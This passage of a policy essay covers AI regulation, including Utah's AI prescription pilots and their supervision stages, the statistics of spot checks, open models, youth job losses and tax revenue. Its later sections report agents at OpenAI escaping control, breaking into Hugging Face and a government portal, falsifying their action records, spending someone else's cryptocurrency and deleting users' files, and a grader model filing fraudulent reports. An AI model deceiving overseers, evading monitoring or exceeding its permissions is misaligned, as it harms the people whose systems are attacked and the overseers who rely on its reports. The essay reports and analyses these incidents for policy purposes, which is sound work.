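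A "no regret" measure helps whichever view is right, but it can still be a poor use of money. A grant to local newspapers may strengthen democracy without making a water company harder to hack. A funder who accepts all three groups must still choose among the measures in each. Incident reporting and government expertise are good places to start because later decisions depend on them.

The measures in the last group also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A government can merge two regulators if having both turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. Being ready to change course therefore offers little protection with open models.

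### A procedure for a sector regulator

A regulator of medicine, insurance or transport could turn this programme into a routine with four steps:

1. List the ways the sector uses AI, task by task, and rank them by how much harm a wrong answer would do, how hard it would be to undo and how soon anyone would notice.
2. Start the consequential uses under close supervision, with a person approving each decision, and write down in advance what results would justify less.
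3. Collect reports of errors and near-misses from customers, staff and other businesses as well as from the company that runs the system.
4. Loosen supervision when the results meet the target, and tighten it after a serious incident or a major change to the system.

The first step should go task by task because risk varies so much within a sector. An insurer may use AI to read scanned forms, where a mistake is usually a nuisance, and to reject claims, where a mistake could ruin a family. A rule that labels all insurance AI "high-risk" treats both uses alike.

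### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried something close to this procedure. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust or suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health uses a questionnaire and face scans to diagnose acne and issue initial prescriptions.

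The pilot covers a task where mistakes do limited harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the app may prescribe only certain creams and other topical drugs. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. As a general rule, the office requires more evidence before a trial when errors would be more harmful or harder to undo.

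ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes physician supervision that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician checks a 10% sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reported one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

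The company has to report any severe event within 24 hours, and a physician must then once again approve every prescription. A licensed physician is responsible for each prescription, and patients keep their right to sue. These terms give the company reasons to find errors itself.

An earlier Utah pilot is a better test of how this works in practice. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals, with physicians authorising each one in the first phase. Over the first five months, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That agreement rate is below the 95% that Nolla needs. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review.

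The state also tightened Doctronic's terms. At first the whole pilot could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 separately, because a total made up mostly of common, simple drugs would be weak evidence about the rest. The state removed two drugs from the list as well.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. According to the health law firm Hooper Lundy, the board urged the state to suspend the pilot, and the AI office refused because it judged the system to be operating safely. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the state had no interest in any company's finances. But the office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so it needs a critic with a narrower job. The office now discusses proposals with a working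 group from the board. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for having several regulators looks sound here.

Evidence of benefit is scarcer than evidence of safety. The office's status report on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, published about three months after launch, had no robust evidence that patients were better off, because the office had postponed most measurements of benefit until later phases. A regulator should start measuring benefit earlier, since even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it.

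### What a sample can and cannot detect

Suppose Nolla's app issues 500 prescriptions a month in the last stage. (This number is invented.) A physician checks 10% of them and finds no errors in the 50 cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 50 clean checks is (1 − p)^50. To find the highest error rate that would still produce such a result one time in twenty, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

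After 50 checks that find no errors, nearly 6% of prescriptions could still be wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. Ruling out an error rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean checks, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Checks from several months can be added together only if the system has stayed the same, so the count should restart after a major update.

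The same problem affects the decision to move from one stage to the next. If the physicians agree with the app on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious event, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 170. That may be tolerable as a starting point for acne cream, where other evidence suggests the risk is far lower, but not for a heart drug.

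As with comprehension audits, random checks catch widespread failures much more reliably than rare ones. An error that affects one prescription in a thousand has about a 5% chance of appearing in a month's sample and less than a 50% chance of appearing in a year's.

Errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose patients with a certain skin tone make up 5% of the app's users, and the app is wrong for a fifth of them. The overall error rate is 1%, and a random sample of 50 would miss the problem about six times in ten. If the physician instead checked 20 patients from that group, they would find an error about 99% of the time. Regulators should therefore choose part of the sample deliberately rather than at random.

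Reviewers also miss errors. If a physician notices only half of them, finding none in 50 checks is compatible with a true error rate of almost 12%. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI will also miss whatever the patient left out, such as a pregnancy. Reports from patients and pharmacists can reveal some of these cases because they cover everyone who uses the app, but only if someone connects the harm to the prescription and reports it.

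### Rules that block useful adoption

If Utah permanently required a physician to approve every acne prescription, the state would lose much of the pilot's benefit, which is treatment from $4.99 a month without the wait for an appointment.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about rules that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. Under such a rule, an app whose work physicians spot-check might carry the same legal burden as one that nobody checks, so a company would have less reason to pay for the checks. They also object to making a model's developer responsible for risks in a particular hospital or bank, because the developer can't foresee them. Both objections are warnings about how rules might go wrong, not evidence that regulation has already held AI back.

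Governments can be too careless or too cautious in their own use of AI. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Yet people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare, partly because public agencies are too cautious to offer anything similar. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley calls the habit behind this caution a "procedure fetish" and warns that agencies also lose legitimacy when they perform badly.

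Clear rules can speed adoption. A 2000 US law made electronic signatures valid and helped people trust online contracts. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Utah's approach gives companies some of that clarity, though only under state law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

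Governments can also fund things that make AI more useful but that private companies tend to neglect. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, list training for workers, digitised public records and a better energy supply. Expiry dates on new rules would also help, because they would force regulators to re-examine the evidence. Utah's pilots end after a year unless the state extends them.

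### The case against nonproliferation

Some people would rather limit who can obtain powerful AI than prepare everyone for its use. Nonproliferation policies include export controls, licences to build AI, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose them with few exceptions, and their argument has four premises:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable AI has already spread, and the cost keeps falling.
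2. Governments therefore cannot enforce the limits without unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh surveillance.
3. Limiting AI to a few suppliers creates single points of failure.
4. Defences at the point of attack work better, and defenders need powerful AI to run them.

The first premise is true of many models but less so of the newest. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, but Anthropic redacted METR's findings because rivals could have learned from them. A limit might therefore keep a capability scarce only temporarily.

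The second premise also depends on time. Criminals will ignore licensing requirements, and monitoring data centres gets less useful as training gets cheaper, but enforcement against the few developers with the largest data centres would weaken gradually over the years.

The third premise is the strongest. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of applications depend on one AI model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. Only the supplier's staff can study the model closely, and a society that relied on keeping it secret would be unprepared if someone leaked it. Narayanan also argues in his slides that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they do come.

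On the fourth premise, Google has used language models to improve automated testing of open-source software, and found vulnerabilities that defenders could then fix. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changes. That condition matters because a defender must find the weakness, write a fix and persuade every hospital to install it, while an attacker needs only one hospital that has not installed the fix.

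Events in 2026 tested both approaches. Just Security reports that on 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for public release and gave it to about 50 partners so they could strengthen their defences first. The US government later placed export controls on Anthropic's models. It lifted them on 30 June after the company agreed to work with officials on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to the think tank AEI.

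The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that such controls give more power to a few companies and agencies, and may divert money from repairing the systems that attackers target. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity. Both objections are strong if restriction is the whole plan. Anthropic's limited release was meant to allow time to build resilience, but 50 partners cannot include most of the hospitals and water companies that would need it.

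### When resilience would come too late

People who hold the research-led view can accept most of this programme and still doubt that it would be ready in time. Suppose a hospital network needs 18 months to replace its software. If attackers' AI doubles in ability every year, it will be 2.8 times as capable by the end of the project. If it doubles every three months, it will be 64 times as capable. (These rates are invented too.)

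Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster progress also gives defenders better AI, which helps them find weaknesses and write fixes. But hospitals still have to buy, test and install the new software, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that organisations change slowly. A criminal gang has much less to reorganise. Their theory of slow diffusion therefore supports their claim that jobs and industries will change gradually, but weakens their case for relying on resilience against sudden attacks.

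Resilience also does little about a developer that keeps its strongest system to itself. Competition and open models elsewhere would not reveal what that system can do, and might not match it. If the system escaped, better email filters and stronger software would still help, but only against the kinds of attack that someone had prepared for. Outside inspection and limits on closed-loop research are therefore also needed, at least until it is clearer whether change is coming from automated research or from wide deployment.

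The two sides disagree most sharply about open models, because releasing a model openly supports competition and independent research but cannot be undone. A government can decide model by model, based on how much harm a new open model would make possible beyond what people can already do with existing models. If the model would add little harm, there is little reason to restrict it. If it adds a dangerous new ability, its developer could give defenders access for some months before releasing it, and the government could extend that period if evidence for the research-led view grows. The period should depend on how long hospitals, utilities and other likely targets take to install fixes.

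## Protecting workers and public revenue

Good regulation makes AI safer to use in hospitals and banks, but even a system that works perfectly can replace workers and deprive the government of the taxes on their wages. Automated research and wide deployment could both cause these losses, though probably at different speeds, and speed largely determines which policies can help.

### Repeated waves or a sudden break

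On the deployment-led view, AI displaces workers in waves. Once AI is good enough for customer service, some firms spend several years reorganising their call centres, while other firms start on bookkeeping or translation. Each wave affects a limited number of occupations, so people who lose work in one can often move to another. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan expects jobs to change radically but not suddenly.

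A small experiment in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) illustrates why. In February, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three tasks from the researcher's own job. The agents built an inaccurate copy of an economic model's website, wrote an article that needed a complete rewrite, and made up footnotes while moving a finished article to a publishing platform. The researcher thought AI would probably manage all three tasks by early 2029, but expected to keep the job for some years after that because the bottleneck would move to other work. For example, if AI writes better podcast questions, the scarce skill becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. AI has improved a lot since February, so those dates may be too late, but the point about bottlenecks does not depend on them.

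On the research-led view, the effects on workers could stay modest for years and then become rapid and broad. While developers direct their best systems at coding, mathematics and their own experiments, most employers notice little. If automated research then produces systems that can do most computer-based work, many occupations could be affected within a year or two of one another. Employers might also have less to reorganise, because an AI that learns a job from colleagues and company documents, as a new recruit does, can fit into the existing process. This easy adoption is the least certain part of the view. Work that requires manual labour, a licence or a customer's trust would still change slowly, so even successful research automation might affect occupations in waves rather than all at once.

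Suppose AI eliminates a tenth of all jobs over ten years in a country of 30 million workers. If the losses come evenly, 300,000 people a year need new work, and a training system with 300,000 one-year places can take them all. If the losses all come in the last two years, 1.5 million people a year lose their jobs. By the end, 2.4 million of them are still waiting for a place, and the last will wait another eight years. Retraining therefore suits gradual change, but when change is sudden, people also need income support while they wait.

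### What the 2026 evidence says about jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known American evidence, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP for firms that together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment in the more and less exposed ones. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

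The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Mass layoffs would have raised departures from exposed jobs, but these fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mostly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist their own work. One possible reason the losses fall on young workers is that AI is good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate brings, and worse at knowledge that comes from years of practice.

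Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they have not measured what AI caused. When they adjust for how many people in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations falls from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Some other change in the market for graduates might explain much of the gap, though the adjustment could also hide a real effect if AI is replacing what graduates learned. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and ADP's sample has too many large firms to represent the whole economy.

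Iscenko and Millet (2026), who criticised an earlier version of the study, point out that vacancies in exposed jobs peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. This is good evidence that something else started the decline, but it does not explain why the gap kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, uses administrative records of hires and departures from 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell after November 2022 by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. The 28% is a fall in new contracts, so it cannot be compared with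 the American 19%, which covers everyone in a job. The number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. As in the American study, the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in those occupations.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause. Swedish researchers link the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, but they also found that young people are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises, according to Örebro University's *Generative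 AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo concluded that AI has affected hiring more than it has displaced existing staff. Evidence from several countries thus supports the claim that young people find it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but there is weaker support for the claim that AI is the main reason.

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI is less useful, because it omits everyone whom companies decided not to hire. It also relies on companies' own explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor), warns that some companies use AI as a cover for layoffs made for other reasons.

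Employers' expectations are also inconclusive. Genre and Parpais report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service firms that use AI more tend to expect faster growth in employment, but this may be because successful firms both buy more AI and hire more people.

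### Why unemployment can stay low

Unemployment depends on how fast people lose jobs as well as on how fast they find them. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With a monthly job-separation rate (s) of 1.5% and a monthly job-finding rate (f) of 30%, unemployment is about 4.8%. If both rates fall by a fifth, to 1.2% and 24%, unemployment stays at about 4.8%, but the average job search lengthens from 3.3 to 4.2 months. Jobs become more secure for people who have them and harder to get for people seeking their first. Hiring and departures have both fallen in the American and French data, so one would expect a steady unemployment rate even if AI were closing off entry-level work.

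The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among that half comes to roughly 1% of all jobs, spread over more than three years in which total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Many of the people missing from those jobs are not officially unemployed. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, and one who stays at university to wait for a better market does not count as looking for work.

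A labour ministry that watches only the unemployment rate would miss all this. It should also track how many school leavers and graduates find full-time work within six months, and in which occupations.

### Will new tasks replace the lost ones?

If AI creates as much work as it takes over, displaced workers need help only until they find new jobs. DG Trésor notes that in past technological revolutions new jobs made up for those that disappeared. Cheaper production lets customers buy more, and workers move to tasks that machines cannot do or that nobody needed before, such as repairing computers. Forecasters have usually found it easier to predict which jobs a machine would eliminate than which new ones would appear, which is a good reason to distrust predictions of permanent mass unemployment.

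In Jones and Tonetti's model, every good needs all of its tasks, so a task that only people can do becomes more valuable as machines make everything else cheap. In one of their simulations, people keep a small set of tasks for ever, and wages eventually make up almost all of national income even though nearly all other tasks are automated. Workers might therefore do well even without new tasks, as long as some old ones remain and enough people can do them.

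The reply is that earlier machines could not learn the new tasks. Looms put weavers out of work but could not do the jobs in the factory office. If AI can learn a new occupation faster than people can train for it, employers may give the new work to AI from the start. On another of Jones and Tonetti's paths, machines eventually do every task and capital receives all the income. The Epoch AI researcher expects bottlenecks to protect jobs for longer than most people think, but also expects all of those bottlenecks to disappear eventually.

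Even if new work appears in time, it may go to different people. A 50-year-old translator is unlikely to fill a vacancy for an electrician 300 kilometres away. The historical record is reassuring about the total number of jobs over decades, but much less so about individual workers over five years. It is also a better guide under the deployment-led view than under the research-led view, because in the latter AI might keep learning new tasks as quickly as employers invent them. Under either view, governments should plan for a difficult transition and build a system that still works if the transition is long.

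### Matching support to the speed of displacement

Retraining works if the new occupation still needs workers when the course ends. If change comes mainly from wide deployment, a ministry can see which jobs are growing and retrain people for them. If AI abilities are rising quickly across all kinds of work, a two-year course may prepare someone for work that AI can do by the time they graduate. Short courses with an employer who has already promised a job reduce that risk.

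Wage insurance covers part of the lost income when someone who loses a job takes a new one that pays less. Someone who earned €4,000 a month and now earns €3,000 might receive half the difference, €500 a month, for two years. This encourages people to take a new job early instead of waiting for one that pays as well as the last. Wage insurance costs little to run and can start within weeks, but it doesn't help people who can't find a job.

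Automatic income support pays people when they lose work, without waiting for a new law. It can keep up with the fastest job losses if the payment system already exists, but its cost rises with the number of people paid. In the country of 30 million workers, paying €1,500 a month for a year costs €5.4 billion if 1% of workers (300,000 people) receive it, and €27 billion if 5% (1.5 million) do.

Shorter hours spread the remaining work among existing staff. If AI does a tenth of a department's work, the employer can cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 36 instead of dismissing one person in ten, and the state can make up part of the lost pay, as Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme does in recessions. Such an arrangement can start almost immediately and keeps teams together while managers find out what AI can do. But it holds people in a shrinking occupation if the work never comes back.

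| Measure | Speed of displacement it can handle | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Slow: one or two occupations at a time, over years | The target job disappears too, or places run out |
| Wage insurance | Slow to moderate, while other jobs are plentiful | Few employers are hiring |
| Shorter hours | Sudden but partial or temporary | AI takes over whole jobs for good |
| Automatic income support | Sudden and broad | The money runs out, or payments start late |
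| Changes in taxation | Slow to pass, so best done in advance | Income has already moved out of the government's reach |

Several of these measures would not help the people the 2026 evidence is about. A 23-year-old who has never had a job has no previous wage to insure and no hours to shorten, and in many countries has not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefit. Paid apprenticeships or a temporary subsidy for employers who hire beginners would help that person. A subsidy costs more than it seems to, because some of it goes to firms that would have hired anyway. But if experienced staff are valuable partly because of what they learned in junior jobs, a country that lets those jobs disappear will be short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can replace them too.

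### How a shift in income reduces tax revenue

Many governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so they can lose revenue even while the economy grows. Suppose output is 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, and owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%. Revenue is

60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.15 = 18 + 6 = 24

If 15 points of income move from labour to capital, revenue becomes

45 × 0.30 + 55 × 0.15 = 13.5 + 8.25 = 21.75

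The government has lost 2.25, or 9% of its revenue, although the country is as rich as before. Output must grow by about 10% to bring revenue back to 24, since 24 / 21.75 ≈ 1.10. At 2% growth a year, that takes five years. If the shift took ten years, revenue would still grow, but by less than the treasury had expected. The same shift in one year would leave a budget shortfall just as claims for support were rising. Even once revenue returned to 24, it would not cover everything it did before, because the pay of nurses and teachers tends to rise with output.

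Countries that import their AI have a bigger problem. If the 15 points go to a foreign supplier that pays no tax there, revenue falls to 19.5, and the rest of the tax base has to grow by 23% to make up the loss.

INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that over the past two years employment in computer programming has been falling in France and the United States while the industry's value added has been rising. Unless pay per programmer has risen fast enough to compensate, this is a small-scale example of income shifting from labour to capital. A finance ministry would not see such a shift in output forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output per person follows much the same path for 75 years whether the income goes to labour or to capital.

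A government could tax both kinds of income at the same rate. A rate of 24% would raise 24 both before and after the shift, and employers would no longer have a tax reason to replace a worker with software. But the tax on capital would rise from 15% to 24% at once, which could discourage investment or drive profits abroad. In this example, the government could instead leave the tax on wages alone and raise the rate on capital to about 19% as the shift happens. Higher taxes on consumption would also raise money regardless of who earns the income, but they take a larger share from people who spend all they have, including those who have just lost their jobs.

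A special tax on AI has the same problem of definition as a ban on self-improvement, although it looks more direct than a general tax on capital income. Tax inspectors would have to decide which software replaces workers and which helps them do more. A general tax avoids that question. If change comes mainly from wide deployment, a finance ministry can phase in the tax over several budgets. If it comes mainly from automated research, it would be wise to pass the law now and let the rate rise only if labour's share of income falls below a set level, because legislatures seldom agree on a new tax in the middle of a crisis.

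### A trigger for support

A government can use the same approach for spending by starting support automatically when a chosen indicator passes a fixed level. One candidate is new claims for unemployment benefit from people in the most exposed occupations. For example, extra income support might begin when claims stand 20% above their level a year earlier for two months in a row, and end when they have stayed below that level for six months.

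Requiring a second month reduces false alarms. Suppose random variation pushes claims above the threshold in one month out of twenty. A rule based on a single month would then have a 46% chance of triggering falsely at least once in a year. Requiring two months in a row cuts this to about 3%, if each month's error is independent of the last. In practice, a strike or a change in how officials classify occupations can distort claims for several months, so the true figure would be higher.

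Waiting for the second month also delays help. If losses begin in January, the January figures arrive in February and the February figures in March, and payments start in April. By then, in the example of 30 million workers, about 75,000 people would have lost their jobs if displacement were gradual, and about 375,000 if it were sudden. A single month with claims 50% above the previous year's should therefore be enough to start payments.

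A recession would set off this trigger too. That hardly matters for income support, because people without work need money whatever the cause. The rule should not require proof that AI was responsible, since researchers with excellent data still can't provide it almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Tying support to layoffs that companies attribute to AI would be worse, because it would give companies and workers a reason to blame AI. Retraining needs stronger evidence than income support does, because if officials persuade people to leave accounting in what turns out to be an ordinary recession, those people lose years of experience unnecessarily.

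Lawmakers also have to set the trigger's formula in advance. Using data up to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported a 13% decline in employment for young workers in AI-exposed jobs, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The simpler measure they now prefer gives 15% for the same month. A trigger set at 14% would have gone off only under the simpler measure.

New unemployment claims do not count young people who were never hired, so a separate trigger, based on first-job figures, should release apprenticeship funding. Those figures are published with a delay, but the decline they would detect has also been slow. If employment fell suddenly, even monthly claims data might come too late for a government to build a payment system from scratch. A finance ministry could therefore begin testing that system when outside evaluators report that progress at a leading AI developer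 has reached three times its earlier pace without faster growth in compute. If that is a false alarm, the government will have paid for a test, but it will have a system it can use in the next recession.

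## Using warnings and the time to adapt

A ministry can tie income support to unemployment claims because it knows in advance what to measure. Responses to many other dangers from AI can't be set by a formula, and governments tend to act on them only after something has gone wrong. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger clearly enough to change policy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) applies the term to the July break-in. Whether governments can rely on such events, and on having time to respond, depends a good deal on whether change comes from automated research or from wide deployment.

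### What turns an incident into a warning

Even a frightening incident may change nothing unless four conditions are met. Someone has to notice it, and someone has to understand and explain what it implies about larger dangers. People who were not there then have to believe the explanation, and an institution needs the staff and legal powers to act on it.

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the means to detect the accident, understand it and organize a response were already in place. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted there had been an accident. Physicists knew what the radiation meant and where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months, countries had agreed on a treaty on early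 notification of accidents and another on assistance.

When AI is in wide use, much of the harm falls on customers, who can complain. In July 2026, several software developers said that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). They could notice and report the damage without OpenAI's help. Slow harms are harder to trace to a cause. Almost four years of data on young workers have not settled how much of the fall in hiring AI caused. But courts, labour ministries and medical regulators already exist, so someone can usually act once the cause is clear.

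Automated research inside a developer produces far fewer events that an outsider could see than wide deployment does. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that public documents described in enough detail, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The public part of the list therefore comes entirely from developers and omits any incident they missed or left out.

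### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and restarted its tests. The leaders of that response did not know what the team had seen in May, or did not understand why it mattered. Within days the agents were online again and breaking into Hugging Face.

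Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI security engineer told a conference that the company's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until they learned of the disclosure. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting the company, and none did.

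So people had noticed part of the problem almost eight weeks before anyone with authority understood it. Outsiders learned of it because the agents attacked another company, which had its own reasons to investigate and publish. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public would have depended on OpenAI to find the problem and disclose it.

OpenAI then invited outside investigators, which gave others more reason to believe the account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in a total of six days at the company. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds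 that about 700 agents joined the attack. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

However, OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the company's safeguards and the full extent of the damage. OpenAI says agents gained control of one of its research clusters on 19 July, after the main period studied. The investigation can therefore support firm conclusions about how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, but not about how close OpenAI came to something worse.

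People can also agree on every fact and still disagree about what the incident means. The models were working under reduced safeguards on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A sceptic could conclude that OpenAI's unrealistic test had caused the behaviour. But developers run a great deal of research under such conditions, and agents that do automated research will often meet problems nobody has solved. Also, about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to the model family that customers were complaining about that month.

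### Nineteen incidents and a late email

In September, OpenAI began voluntarily publishing reports of misalignment incidents under a new framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one that it rated critical, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment with someone else's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September.

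OpenAI found many of these cases by searching old records, so the count partly reflects how thoroughly it searched. A longer list therefore doesn't prove that agents are misbehaving more often. Anyone tracking the trend should record both when each incident happened and when the company found it, and should ask how many runs the company searched.

Searching may also become less reliable. In the latest of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that its Astra model's written reasoning now reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Developers rely on AI graders and on models' written reasoning to notice problems, so finding no new incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

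The Australian Medicare breach is the best-documented case of what happens after a company finds an incident. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages the government released in November.

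| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to a record in OpenAI's files | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia, the agency in charge | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The company accounts for 83 of the 92 days, and the government for the other nine. OpenAI emailed the agency about a "security vulnerability" at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, until a routine daily check of the inbox. The agency then spent several days confirming the flaw before it told the offices responsible for national cybersecurity and AI safety. Its staff were treating the email as a report of a software fault. It was one, but the more important news was that a company had lost control of an AI agent on a government system.

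### Would job losses prepare people for a loss of control?

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett expect disruption to be "diffuse and salient", meaning widespread and highly visible. They conclude that planners should not assume public opinion will stay the same until transformative AI arrives, because several waves of job losses will have changed it by then.

If a first large wave of job losses to AI changes what voters support, a law that has no chance today may pass, so drafting it early is worth the effort. But voters who have seen AI replace accountants have learned little about whether AI systems obey the people in charge of them, because a system that replaces an accountant is doing what the employer wanted.

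The point can be put in numbers, which are invented here. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of AI systems would resist human control. Mass layoffs among accountants are about equally likely whether or not that is true, so the estimate should stay at 10%. If investigators instead find agents hiding their actions from human staff, and such a finding is three times as likely when the danger is real, the estimate rises to 25%:

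(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.30 / 1.20 = 25%

Job losses could still help indirectly. They would show that AI is capable enough to matter, and they might bring the money and political support to build a regulator that could later deal with other dangers. But job losses could also draw effort away from those dangers. A government under pressure over jobs might tax automation or restrict AI in offices, and neither policy would affect a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

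Alarm rose in Washington in September 2026 because of incidents inside AI developers and warnings from their staff. So far, this has come before any large wave of job losses, contrary to the expected order. Public concern was prominent but not widespread. Erdil and Barnett could fairly reply that a few weeks of alarm are not the profound shift they predicted. But the order matters for planning because it means a research-led warning can reach the public first, at least when agents break into other people's computers.

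### How Washington and Canberra responded

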